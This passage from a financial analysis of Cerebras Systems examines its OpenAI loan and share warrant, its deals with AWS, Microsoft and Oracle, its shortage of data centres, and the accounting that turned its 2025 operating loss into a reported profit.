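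The ban has limits, since both AWS and Microsoft made deals with Cerebras in 2026. Either the clause does not name them or it allows those deals. But few companies need fast inference on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI's direct rivals are among them. The clause therefore makes it harder for Cerebras to replace OpenAI, its most important customer.

### The $1 billion loan

OpenAI paid out the loan in January 2026 to help Cerebras expand its engineering, manufacturing and data centres. Interest is 6% a year, or $60 million on the full amount. Cerebras will repay the loan in equal instalments over three years, starting after it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts, a third of the total. It must in any case repay everything by 31 December 2032 and may repay early without a penalty.

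Cerebras can also repay the loan in computing, hardware or services, and OpenAI waives the interest on any part repaid this way. That part then works as an interest-free advance payment for what Cerebras delivers. Cerebras had begun repaying the loan this way by the end of March 2026.

Cerebras had already received large advance payments from G42 and MBZUAI, and customer deposits brought in $640 million of cash in 2024. But OpenAI obtained stronger protection than an ordinary customer would, because its loan is secured and it has rights over the bank account that holds the money.

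Those rights take effect if the MRA ends for any reason other than a serious breach that OpenAI has failed to fix, or if certain other events occur. OpenAI can then tell the bank to stop following Cerebras's instructions and decide what happens to the money in the account. It may also demand immediate repayment of the whole outstanding balance, with interest.

This was a serious threat in early 2026. Cerebras had about $1.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025 and received another $2 billion in January, half of it from this loan. The IPO brought in a further $5.4 billion, after which Cerebras could have repaid OpenAI easily, though losing the contract would hurt the company far more than repaying the loan.

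### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant covers 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each, or $334.45 in total, whereas IPO investors paid $5.55 billion for 30 million shares.

OpenAI cannot buy the shares until they "vest", which happens when OpenAI meets the conditions attached to them. The table values each part at the IPO price and at the closing price on 4 December 2026, which was $105.36 according to Prior.

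| Condition | Shares | Part of the warrant | Value at $185 | Value at $105.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | 13.3% | $0.82 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays a set amount of fees | 5,574,171 | 16.7% | $1.03 billion | $0.59 billion |
| Computing capacity reaches agreed delivery dates | 23,411,518 | 70.0% | $4.33 billion | $2.47 billion |
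| **Total** | **33,445,026** | **100%** | **$6.19 billion** | **$3.52 billion** |

The $40 billion test uses the average share price over 30 days, and Cerebras passes it at about $180 a share, close to the IPO price. The shares traded far above that at first, so this part of the warrant may have vested within weeks of the listing, regardless of how much OpenAI had paid by then. A later fall in the price does not undo the vesting.

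The last part vests in stages. OpenAI can earn all of it only by using its whole option and buying 2 gigawatts.

虎嗅网 puts OpenAI's potential stake at 12%. That matches the share counts in the prospectus if all staff awards and warrants count as shares but the 30 million shares sold in the IPO are left out. Including those 30 million lowers the stake to 10.9%.

The shares would give OpenAI little formal power. They carry no votes. Each can convert into one of the voting shares sold to the public, but the founders, staff and early investors held about 99% of the votes after the IPO through a class with 20 votes a share. OpenAI's influence comes from its orders. It can require Cerebras to register the shares for resale, which would make a large block easier to sell on the market.

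The warrant expires on 24 December 2035, or earlier if OpenAI has no binding purchases or payments left under the contract. In that case, OpenAI has five business days to exercise whatever has vested. OpenAI therefore can't drop the contract and keep the warrant, but it can keep any shares it has already bought.

### How large a discount the shares represent

OpenAI receives shares as it pays for computing, which has the same effect as a discount. To earn the whole warrant, OpenAI would have to buy two gigawatts, which would cost about $53 billion at the price per megawatt in its $20 billion contract for 750 megawatts. The warrant was worth $6.19 billion at the IPO price, or about 12% of that spending. Dividing the warrant's value by the $20 billion contract gives 31%, which is too high because buying 750 megawatts earns only part of the warrant.

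A fairer estimate counts only the shares OpenAI would receive for buying 750 megawatts, which are the first two parts of the warrant and some of the third. If the third part vests evenly with each megawatt, the total is 18.8 million shares. The table also includes $82.02, Cerebras's estimate of its share value in December 2025, because it is closest to the value the two sides thought they were exchanging.

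| Purchase | Price of the computing | Shares earned | Discount at $82.02 | Discount at $105.36 | Discount at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 megawatts | $20 billion | 18.8 million | 7.7% | 9.9% | 17.4% |
| 2 gigawatts | $53.3 billion | 33.4 million | 5.1% | 6.6% | 11.6% |

On these assumptions, Cerebras gave OpenAI a discount of about 8% when they signed. That does not seem unusual for such a large order, though the discount grew as the share price rose. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces their stake. The warrants also lower revenue. 24/7 Wall St. reports that Cerebras deducted $36.4 million for customer warrants in the third quarter, though some of that may relate to G42, which had also received warrants.

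The loan looks more expensive once the shares are counted. OpenAI earned 4.46 million of them just by paying out the loan, and at $82.02 each they were worth $366 million, as much as six years of interest on the full $1 billion.

### Do the two companies finance each other?

虎嗅网 notes that OpenAI is Cerebras's largest customer, its lender and the holder of a nearly free warrant. Critics of such arrangements worry that money can circulate between the companies involved. OpenAI lends Cerebras cash to build machines and then rents them. The contract raises Cerebras's share price, which makes OpenAI's warrant more valuable, and OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay its bills. Investors might then mistake this for outside demand.

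In the most worrying kind of supplier finance, the seller lends the buyer money to purchase its goods, and sales collapse when the lending stops. That is unlikely here because OpenAI, the buyer, lent money to Cerebras, the seller, and would have to find most of the purchase price elsewhere. The shares OpenAI would earn on 750 megawatts were worth about $2 billion at the December share price, which would leave it about $18 billion to find.

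OpenAI has to buy computing to earn 70% of the warrant's shares. Another 13% vested in return for the loan, before Cerebras had delivered much, and the remaining 17% could vest through a high share price alone. G42's two warrants had even looser conditions, since both had fully vested, and G42 exercised them within weeks, the first in January 2026 and the second, for 1.66 million shares, in April.

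The criticism is stronger on price. OpenAI agreed to pay more than $20 billion for a package of computing and shares, so outsiders cannot tell what it would have paid for the computing alone. Its order also raised the value of the Cerebras shares in the package. The full warrant would have been worth $1.2 billion at the price investors paid in September 2025, and $2.7 billion by Cerebras's December estimate.

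If OpenAI cut back, Cerebras would lose orders, its share price would fall, and it might have to repay the loan at the same time. OpenAI's warrant would also lose some of its value, which gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed. But the warrant was a small asset for a company reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### Codex-Spark and the first Ultrafast mode

In February 2026, a month after announcing the contract, OpenAI began using Cerebras machines for a public product, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips* called this OpenAI's first production deployment on non-Nvidia hardware.

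OpenAI was careful not to present this as a break with Nvidia, calling that partnership "foundational" and keeping Nvidia's chips for training. Earlier in the month, after Reuters reported that OpenAI was unhappy with some Nvidia chips, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Nvidia makes "the best chips in the world" and that OpenAI hoped to remain a "gigantic customer". Cerebras had won the role of supplier for work where response time matters most.

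That role grew on 13 August, when OpenAI announced a separate, faster class of service for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it described as its most intelligent model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says the service is "Powered by Cerebras" and will come first to the company's API. Only selected customers could use it at first, according to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*.

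The launch partly answered a doubt about the technology. 虎嗅网 had argued in June that the 44 GB of memory on each wafer would confine Cerebras to small models. It also put each wafer's external bandwidth at 150 GB a second, less than a sixth of a single Nvidia GPU's, which slows any model spread over several wafers. It saw Cerebras's market value as a bet on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It expected Cerebras to do well if models of about 120 billion parameters could match the trillion-parameter models of a year earlier.

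Two months later, OpenAI was running its leading model on Cerebras machines. The machines could evidently run large models, at least for a limited group of customers. The number of wafers OpenAI needed and the cost of each token cannot be worked out from the advertised speed, so it is unclear whether such a service would make economic sense for everyone.

### The report about GPT-6.1 Sol

According to 杨, CNBC reported in late September that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia GPUs, not Cerebras chips, for the Ultrafast mode of its newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Cerebras had been promoting a mode with the same name six weeks earlier. Investors feared that OpenAI was moving its most important inference work to Nvidia, and Cerebras's shares fell sharply.

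Altman replied on X that Friday, calling Cerebras a close partner and saying the two companies were still working closely together on speed. In the remarks 杨 quotes, he did not deny that GPT-6.1 Sol's fast mode ran on Nvidia chips. His reply is consistent with OpenAI using both suppliers.

Analysts at Citi left their revenue forecasts for Cerebras up to 2028 unchanged. They thought it too early to draw conclusions, because they expected AI companies to launch their newest models on hardware the companies already run and later move them to outside suppliers or Cerebras's cloud. This is plausible, because engineers have to adapt each new model to Cerebras's wafer, whereas OpenAI has years of experience with GPUs. If the analysts are right, Cerebras may repeatedly miss the first weeks after a launch, when interest in a model is high.

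The contract limits the immediate damage to Cerebras because its take-or-pay terms require OpenAI to pay for the capacity Cerebras delivers, whichever chips OpenAI chooses for a particular model. The report matters more for decisions OpenAI has yet to make, such as whether to extend the tranches or buy the optional 1.25 gigawatts. OpenAI has less reason to do either if Nvidia's GPUs can provide a fast mode that customers accept.

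But in the same week as the CNBC report, the site that published 杨's article reported plans for a $500 subscription called "Pro Max". It would include OpenAI's fastest tools for general work and coding, which might use Cerebras computing.

Prior puts OpenAI's share of third-quarter revenue at 34%, or about $72 million, up from about $58 million in the second quarter. The increase supports Feldman's statement in November that business with OpenAI had grown. It does not settle the September question, because the quarter ended within days of the report and the revenue reflects capacity that OpenAI had ordered long before.

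Customers had less need to choose between Cerebras and Nvidia after 1 December, when the companies announced a multi-year partnership. In the joint system, Nvidia's GB300 machines process the prompt, Cerebras's CS-3 machines generate the answer, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates them. Nvidia said that the service was due in Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year and that installation in customers' own data centres had begun. The companies planned to add Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. A customer such as OpenAI could then buy more from both companies for the same service, though Nvidia would receive part of the spending.

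### Whether OpenAI can pay

Two days after that announcement, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running almost 20% below its fourth-quarter target. Prior puts OpenAI's sales at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as in September.

Once Cerebras has delivered all 750 megawatts, OpenAI will owe it $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, depending on whether the tranches run for four years or three. That is 10% to 13% of OpenAI's sales at the November rate. OpenAI could probably afford this bill if it were the only one, but it has made much larger commitments to other companies. Earlier in 2026, the rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of the contracted work of Oracle, a cloud computing provider. Oracle's total contracted work has since grown to $664 billion.

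## From selling machines to renting computing: AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and the shortage of data centres

The OpenAI contract turned Cerebras from a company that mainly sold machines into one that mainly rents out computing. In 2025, it earned $358.4 million from hardware and $151.6 million from cloud and other services. In the third quarter of 2026, hardware brought in $68.9 million and cloud $141.9 million. Cerebras could have made the change faster if it had found enough data centres for the machines it was able to build.

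### How the two businesses earn money

When Cerebras sells a machine, it records the price as revenue straight away. It usually sells support with the machine and records that income over the life of the contract, under "cloud and other services". Some of the revenue in that category therefore comes from hardware customers. Bob Komin, the chief financial officer, told analysts in June that support has a much higher margin than the machines, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

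Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making the machines and running the service. Suppose, using invented figures, that a machine costs $1.2 million to build. If Cerebras sells it for $2 million, it records all the revenue at once and has a gross margin of 40%.

Cerebras could instead rent the machine out for $1 million a year over four years and pay $100,000 a year for space and power. Revenue would total $4 million and the gross margin would be 60%. But the first quarter would bring in only $250,000, and Cerebras would need 16 months to recover the machine's cost. A company that moves from selling to renting grows more slowly at first and needs far more cash, even if renting is the better business in the end.

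Cerebras's spending shows why it needs cash. The company reported buying $549 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, up from $185 million a year earlier. Cloud and other services brought in $209 million over the same six months.

In return, Cerebras gets steadier income. The founders write in the prospectus of "recurring revenue as well as lumpier hardware revenue", and the accounts show that hardware revenue is uneven. It was $70 million in the second quarter of 2025, about $122 million in the fourth and $54 million in the second quarter of 2026.

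### The shift in figures

The table combines the company's results with third-quarter figures from 24/7 Wall St. and 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Period | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Cloud's share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $358.4m | $151.6m | 30% | 39% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $110.6m | $82.8m | 43% | 45% |
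| Second quarter of 2026 | $54.1m | $126.0m | 70% | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68.9m | $141.9m | 67% | 20% |

These figures exaggerate the decline in hardware revenue because Cerebras deducts the cost of customers' warrants from revenue. In the second quarter, it deducted $28 million from hardware revenue alone, which fell 23% from a year earlier but would have risen 17% without the deduction. In the third quarter, hardware revenue fell 29% and would have fallen 11% without the deduction.

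Komin had expected hardware sales to fall for a few quarters, because Cerebras was putting most of its new machines into its own cloud. He added that this could change quickly. OpenAI may take its computing either as a cloud service or as machines in its own data centres, and taking machines would move some of the contract's revenue from cloud to hardware.

### Why the gross margin fell

Gross profit fell from $86.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $25.6 million in the second, although total revenue fell by only 7%. About $42 million of the $61 million drop came from higher warrant costs and another $14 million from share awards to staff, neither of which uses cash.

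Without those items and the data centre costs that OpenAI reimburses, gross profit fell by only about $4 million, but revenue on the same basis rose by $19 million. On this measure, which Cerebras calls "core", the margin fell from 46.5% to 40.6%.

Cerebras was paying to rent back machines it had already sold. Komin said the core margin would have been about five percentage points higher without the additional rentals, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026). Five percentage points of that quarter's core revenue is about $10 million.

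OpenAI's reimbursements also lower the reported margin. Cerebras passes on certain data centre costs to OpenAI at a 3% markup and counts the whole payment as revenue. In the second quarter, this added $14.5 million to revenue but only $0.4 million to gross profit. Komin expects these amounts to grow, so the reported margin could stay low even if the rest of the business improves.

第一财经 compares the third quarter's reported 20% margin with analysts' expectation of 35.7%, but the analysts were most likely estimating the core margin, which Cerebras had forecast at 38% to 40%. Adding back the quarter's $36.4 million of warrant costs raises the reported margin to about 32%, and leaving out OpenAI's reimbursements as well raises it to about 34%. If staff share awards cost as much as in the second quarter, the core margin was roughly 40%, as forecast.

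### The AWS agreement

AWS was the first of the largest cloud companies to agree to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres. The two companies signed a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal, in March 2026. Unlike many term sheets, it was binding, but Cerebras and AWS still had to negotiate the full contract.

Cerebras and AWS completed their agreement in the week of 23 June, more than five weeks after the IPO. The founders had presented the AWS partnership in the prospectus next to the OpenAI contract, so investors in May were relying partly on a deal whose full terms the two companies had not yet settled.

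The deal came with a warrant for Amazon to buy 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each, or about $270 million in total. Amazon gains only if the share price is above $100. The warrant would have given it a profit of $229 million at the IPO price, but only about $14 million at the closing price on 4 December. Cerebras conceded much less to Amazon than to OpenAI, which pays almost nothing for its shares.

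The AWS service divides each request between two kinds of chip:

1. A customer sends a prompt to AWS, which can direct it either to the combined system or to other machines.
2. Amazon's Trainium3 chips read the whole prompt at once (prefill) and produce the stored context.
3. The stored context travels over a network to a Cerebras CS-3.
4. The CS-3 writes the answer one token at a time (decode), while the Trainium chips start on another prompt.

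Cerebras says this arrangement raises throughput, the total output for all users, up to fivefold without slowing the answers. If the entire gain came from moving prompt processing off the wafer, the wafer must previously have spent about four fifths of its time on prompts. That is plausible for coding tools, which read long files and write short changes, but less so for models that reason at length.

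The weakness is that AWS has to decide in advance how many chips of each kind to install. If users start sending shorter prompts and asking for longer answers, Trainium chips will stand idle while requests queue for the wafers. Cerebras's executives acknowledged this in June and argued that the design best suits the largest cloud companies, which have enough traffic to send each system the kind of work it was built for.

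They could not say how the value would be split between Trainium and Cerebras, because nobody had yet fully deployed such a system. Cerebras also declined to give the size of the AWS deal, even when an analyst asked whether it meant tens or hundreds of megawatts. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, guessed in August that AWS could bring in $1 billion or more in 2027.

AWS plans to offer the service through Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Feldman expected the first revenue from large cloud companies around mid-2027, with larger amounts from 2028. Most of Arcuri's $1 billion would therefore have to come in within six months, which looks optimistic.

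Cerebras's partnership with AMD uses the same division of work, but in Cerebras's own cloud. Feldman indicated that Cerebras would buy AMD's machines and keep the rental income. This gives Cerebras a larger share of the revenue than it can expect from AWS, but Cerebras also has to provide the money and the data centre.

### Microsoft and Oracle

On 12 November, Cerebras announced Microsoft as a customer. Wheatley reported that Cerebras had also recently signed a deal with Oracle. Feldman expected revenue from Microsoft to begin in the first quarter of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) gives the same date.

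Cerebras gave few details of the Microsoft agreement. Without its size, length or any minimum purchase, investors cannot tell whether it is a trial or a large order. If Microsoft installs the machines in its own data centres, Cerebras can grow without finding more space, but if Microsoft rents from the Cerebras cloud, it will have to wait for capacity along with other customers.

Wheatley notes that the company's backlog of contracted work rose only slightly to $26 billion, which did little to ease concerns that the new deals were small. But the backlog is weak evidence of their size because it probably leaves Microsoft out. The figure is from the end of September, and Feldman said the Microsoft agreement was signed about a month before the November announcement. In August, the backlog did not include AWS either.

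The three deals add customers, but Oracle's may reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI less than the other two. OpenAI accounts for a large part of Oracle's contracted work, so Oracle could be buying Cerebras machines to serve OpenAI. Neither the announced terms nor the backlog shows whether it is.

### Why Cerebras ran short of data centres

"Buildings are the limiting factor," Feldman said, as quoted in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026). He told analysts in June that neither demand nor chip supply was limiting growth. Cerebras does not depend on the parts of the supply chain that were scarcest in 2026: the separate high-speed memory that GPUs need, the advanced packaging that joins it to the chip, and TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines. The company expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during the year.

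A suitable building needs a large power supply and cooling, and other AI companies were looking for the same kind of space. Cerebras also started late, signing the OpenAI contract on 24 December 2025. Feldman said that adding much more capacity takes at least six to ten months, so most of the new space could not open before the second half of 2026.

Cerebras had an advantage in its search for data centres because a company can spread inference over smaller sites, while training a large model requires many machines in one place. By August, Cerebras had data centres running or under contract at six locations in the US and four in Canada, as well as in France, Finland and Norway. One Canadian contract, with Bell Canada, covers 120 megawatts.

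Together, these sites are due to provide more than 600 megawatts by the end of 2027. That is less than the 750 megawatts OpenAI alone has ordered for delivery by 2028. Feldman said it was far from enough. OpenAI could close part of the gap by putting machines in its own data centres.

Cerebras argues that the combined systems will ease the shortage because each megawatt will produce more tokens. This should help with customers who pay by the token, but it is less clear how it would help with OpenAI, which ordered a fixed number of megawatts.

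To serve customers sooner, Cerebras rented back some of the machines it had sold to an existing customer, which analysts on the June call identified as G42. Cerebras had already recorded revenue from the sale. Komin expected the rentals to reduce the core margin on cloud services by 10 to 15 percentage points. That margin fell by 11 points in the second quarter, from 52.9% to 41.8%.

The shortage also affected hardware sales, because some buyers were not ready to receive their machines, and it delayed work that Cerebras had already promised. After the third-quarter results, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that cloud computing for large customers was being installed behind the contractual schedule, according to 金融界's *Cerebras(CBRS.US)业绩及指引双双超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

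Morgan Stanley had little reason to exaggerate the problem in its warning, because it had led the IPO, had lent Cerebras money and still recommended the shares. Late delivery is serious because the OpenAI contract lets OpenAI cancel capacity if Cerebras misses its dates. The analysts did not suggest that OpenAI planned to do so.

Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, plus an unused credit line of up to $850 million, so it was not short of money for buildings. Even so, Feldman said in November that the company was reviewing its options for raising more, which suggests it expected the expansion to cost a great deal after 2026.

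### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Cerebras bases its forecasts on core revenue. It beat the first two by 7% to 8%:

| Quarter of 2026 | Forecast core revenue | Actual core revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second | about $194m | $209.9m |
| Third | $214m to $216m | $230.9m |
| Fourth | $310m to $330m | – |

The midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast is 39% above the third quarter. Analysts had expected $271 million. Cerebras also raised its forecast for 2026 to $940–960 million, having forecast $855–865 million in June and $880–890 million in August.

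Most of the latest increase seems to come from the older business of selling hardware. Morgan Stanley's analysts attributed the strong fourth-quarter forecast to hardware sales, which were making up for delays in the cloud business. These sales help revenue in 2026 because Cerebras records them at once, but they are weaker evidence that the company can deliver its backlog, which is mostly cloud computing for OpenAI.

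Komin expected the core gross margin to reach its lowest point in the third quarter and then recover as Cerebras replaced the rented machines with its own. In August, the company forecast a margin of 41% to 43% for all of 2026. Its long-term target is 60% or more.

Cerebras said in August that it planned to "more than triple" revenue in 2027. Zhitong Finance's translated account of the earnings call quotes Feldman as saying "more than double", but the company's press release and an analyst on the same call both said triple. Triple the 2026 forecast at the time would be about $2.7 billion.

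The OpenAI contract gives a rough idea of how much data-centre capacity that would take. At $20 billion for 750 megawatts over three to four years, each megawatt earns $6.7 million to $8.9 million a year. If all the revenue in 2027 came from renting at that price, Cerebras would need an average of 300 to 400 megawatts in operation that year.

Cerebras had contracts for 600 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027. If that capacity opened at an even pace from the start of that year, it would average 300 megawatts over the year, at the bottom of the range. Hardware sales would reduce the capacity needed, but even short delays in opening data centres would make the plan unachievable. At the OpenAI price, a one-month delay at a 100-megawatt site would postpone $56 million to $74 million of revenue.

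## How an operating loss became a reported profit in 2025

Cerebras lost $145.9 million on its operations in 2025 but reported a net profit of $237.8 million. Almost all of the difference came from a $363.3 million gain on shares that G42 had agreed to buy in a funding round but never bought. Promises to sell shares in that round had added $401.3 million to the company's 2024 loss.

### From revenue to net profit

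The figures below come from Cerebras's final prospectus and follow GAAP, the standard US accounting rules.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Direct costs | −167.5 | −310.9 |
| **Gross profit** | **122.7** | **199.1** |
| Research and development | −158.2 | −243.3 |
| Sales and marketing | −21.0 | −70.6 |
| General and administrative | −45.0 | −31.0 |
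| **Operating loss** | **−101.4** | **−145.9** |
| Forward contract liability | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Income tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net result** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |

The operating loss grew by $44 million but fell from 35% to 29% of revenue. Gross margin fell from 42% to 39%. Hardware's margin rose from 35% to 43%, but the margin on cloud and other services fell from 61% to 30% because Cerebras was paying for data centres and machines to run its new inference service.

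Sales and marketing costs more than tripled as the company hired staff and promoted that service. Administrative costs fell, mainly because Cerebras spent less on lawyers and legal settlements than in 2024.

The operating loss is the most useful line in the table for judging how the business performed during the year. Without the forward contract, Cerebras would have had a net loss of $125.5 million in 2025, compared with $80.3 million in 2024.

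### The promise to sell shares to G42

While the national security review delayed G42's purchase, Cerebras was still obliged to sell the group 22.85 million shares at $14.66 each, whatever they were worth by then. This was a forward contract, an agreement to trade something later at a price fixed now.

Such a contract can produce both losses and gains. For example, a company might promise to sell 100 shares next year at $10 each, their current value, so the promise initially costs it nothing. If the shares are worth $25 by the end of the year, the company owes the buyer $2,500 of shares for $1,000, and it records a $1,500 liability and a $1,500 loss. If the buyer then drops out, the liability disappears and the company records a $1,500 gain. The gain cancels out the loss, and no money has changed hands.

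Cerebras's shares rose in the same way. The company recorded a loss of $30.3 million on the promised shares in the second quarter of 2024, $296.9 million in the third and $74.0 million in the fourth. The accounts in its first S-1 stopped at the end of June, so that filing showed less than a tenth of the eventual loss.

About $37.9 million of the loss related to the other investors in the round, who had already paid for their shares. The remaining $363.3 million was the liability to G42 at the end of 2024. That is $15.90 per promised share, which implies that Cerebras then valued each share at about $30.56, more than twice what G42 was due to pay.

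Cerebras removed the liability when the agreement lapsed in the second quarter of 2025. It reported a net profit of $309.5 million for that quarter, despite an operating loss of $57.2 million. It made a net loss in each of the other seven quarters of 2024 and 2025.

Burke called the 2025 profit "an accounting artifact", and he was right that it didn't come from selling machines or computing. But the end of the agreement did benefit existing shareholders, because they no longer had to let G42 buy shares cheaply. At the September 2025 price of $36.23, Cerebras could sell 9.2 million shares instead of 22.85 million to raise the $335 million that G42 would have paid.

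The gain mostly reversed the previous year's loss, so the two years are easier to understand together. Cerebras lost $243.8 million over the two years, and only $37.9 million of that came from the forward contracts, all of it on shares the company delivered.

### Two figures for the same profit

Bloomberg reported a 2025 profit of $87.9 million, while Burke gave $237.8 million. Both are correct, because Burke's figure is the profit of the whole company and Bloomberg's is the part that belonged to holders of ordinary shares.

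Before the IPO, most Cerebras shares were preferred shares, whose holders had a right to part of any profit. Accounting rules therefore required Cerebras to allocate $150.0 million, or 63% of the profit, to those holders, in line with the average proportion of shares they held. The remaining $87.9 million came to $1.64 for each ordinary share.

Preferred shareholders do not bear losses in this calculation, so the whole 2024 net loss of $481.6 million fell on the ordinary shares. The rules also treat a $3.2 million benefit to buyers in that year's funding round as a dividend, which brought the loss to the $484.8 million that Bloomberg compared with the $87.9 million profit for 2025. That profit excludes the preferred shareholders' portion, so it is better to compare the 2024 net loss of $481.6 million with the 2025 net profit of $237.8 million. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at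 the IPO, so the split is no longer needed.

### The company's adjusted losses and the cost of staff shares

Cerebras also published "non-GAAP" results, which leave out items it considers unrepresentative. For 2024 and 2025, it left out the forward contract and the cost of paying staff in shares.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net result under GAAP | −481.6 | +237.8 |
| Remove the forward contract | +401.3 | −363.3 |
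| Add back staff share awards | +58.6 | +49.8 |
| **Non-GAAP net loss** | **−21.8** | **−75.7** |

On this measure, the loss more than tripled in 2025, while the reported result went from a large loss to a profit. The adjusted figure still includes interest on the company's cash. Excluding that interest and tax, the adjusted operating loss was $42.9 million in 2024 and $96.1 million in 2025.

It is easy to defend leaving out the forward contract but harder to defend leaving out staff share awards. Cerebras argues that the awards cost no cash and vary for reasons unrelated to its core operations. But employees accept them as pay, and each new share reduces other shareholders' stakes. The awards can also require cash. Cerebras paid $49.3 million to settle awards in 2025 and recorded the payment under financing, so it does not appear in operating cash flow either.

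The GAAP accounts for 2025 also understated the cost of staff shares. Many employees held restricted stock units, which would become shares only if the employee stayed long enough, usually four years, and Cerebras was sold or went public. Under accounting rules, Cerebras could not record an expense for these units until a sale or IPO looked probable. By the end of 2025, employees had worked long enough to earn 2.9 million of the shares. An IPO on the last day of 2025 would have triggered a charge of $150.5 million, which neither version of the 2025 result includes.

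Cerebras told investors to expect a charge of $370.9 million with the IPO in the second quarter of 2026, much of it for work that employees had done in earlier years. The quarter's GAAP result is therefore a poor guide to the company's running costs, which the earlier accounts had made look too low.

Large charges continue after the IPO because Cerebras records most of the cost of an award early. It treats a four-year award as four separate ones, lasting one, two, three and four years. If each part is worth $100, Cerebras records all of the first part in the first year, along with half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. That comes to $208 of the $400 total. The final year's charge is only $25.

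In the third quarter of 2026, staff share awards cost Cerebras $155.1 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., three times as much as in all of 2025. Some of this may come from performance awards that the board gave the chief executive and the chief technology officer in February. Once the IPO met the awards' performance condition, Cerebras had to record their cost whether or not the share price reached its targets.

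### Where the cash came from

Operating cash flow counts the money that moves in and out through the business, so gains on paper do not affect it. Cerebras's operations brought in $452.0 million in 2024, despite a large net loss that year, and used $10.1 million in 2025, when the company reported a profit.

Customer deposits explain most of the contrast. In 2024, deposits rose by $640.3 million because new advance payments exceeded the value of the prepaid orders Cerebras delivered. In 2025, it delivered more of what customers had already paid for, and deposits fell by $285.9 million. Those deliveries counted as revenue but brought in no new cash.

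Over the two years, Cerebras's operations brought in $441.9 million of cash. But at the end it still held $354.5 million of customer deposits, and its deferred revenue, mostly for services it had yet to provide, had risen by about $148 million. Without those advance payments, its operations would have used about $60 million. Its operating cash flow therefore partly reflects how willing customers were to pay early, though cash flow is useful for showing whether a company can pay its bills.

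It also leaves out equipment purchases, which rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025 as Cerebras built up its cloud. With that spending included, the company used about $393 million in 2025, even though it reported a profit.

### What "core" revenue means in 2026

In 2026, Cerebras began publishing its "core" figures, which adjust revenue as well as costs, mainly because of the warrants it had given customers.

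If a customer pays $100 in cash for computing and earns $8 of shares by doing so, the supplier reports GAAP revenue of $92. Core revenue adds the $8 back and removes the data centre costs that OpenAI reimburses.

The third-quarter reconciliation combines 24/7 Wall St.'s figures with 第一财经's figure of $86 million for core hardware revenue. The split of the warrant cost between the two businesses and the amount of OpenAI's reimbursement are calculated from the other numbers.

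| Millions of dollars | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under GAAP | 68.9 | 141.9 | 210.8 |
| Add back customer warrants | +17.1 | +19.3 | +36.4 |
| Remove OpenAI's reimbursements | – | −16.3 | −16.3 |
| **Core revenue** | **86.0** | **144.9** | **230.9** |

In the first quarter, core revenue was $191.3 million, slightly below the GAAP figure of $193.4 million (Cerebras, 2026), because the reimbursements outweighed the warrants. In the second quarter, core revenue was higher than GAAP revenue, and by a larger margin. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* (2026) reported year-over-year growth of 74% in GAAP revenue and 103% in core revenue.

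GAAP revenue fell 7% in one quarter and rose 17% in the next, while core revenue rose about 10% in both. Core revenue better reflects how much computing and hardware Cerebras is selling, but it leaves out what the company gives away to win the orders, such as the shares OpenAI can earn on its first 750 megawatts. Those shares were worth about $1.5 billion when the two companies signed.

Mixing the two measures can make good results look bad. 24/7 Wall St. compared third-quarter GAAP revenue with analysts' forecast of $214.7 million and reported that Cerebras had narrowly missed it, while 第一财经 compared core revenue with the same forecast and reported that Cerebras had clearly beaten it. The second comparison is almost certainly right, because Cerebras gives analysts its forecasts in core revenue.

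### From a GAAP loss to a core profit

The two measures differ more for profit. In the first quarter, before the IPO charges, Cerebras lost $14.0 million under GAAP and $2.5 million on the core measure, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Tumbles 9% After-Hours Following Mixed First-Quarter Print and Margin Warning* (2026). In the third quarter, it lost $0.67 a share under GAAP but made a profit after adding back the cost of staff shares and warrants.

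The steps below are estimates based on the 20% gross margin and $266.2 million of operating expenses that 第一财经 reports. They assume about 225 million shares.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | 42 |
| Operating expenses | −266 |
| **Operating loss under GAAP** | **−224** |
| Interest and other items, after tax | +73 |
| **Net loss under GAAP** | **−151** |
| Add back staff share awards | +155 |
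| Add back customer warrants | +36 |
| **Core net profit** | **about 40** |

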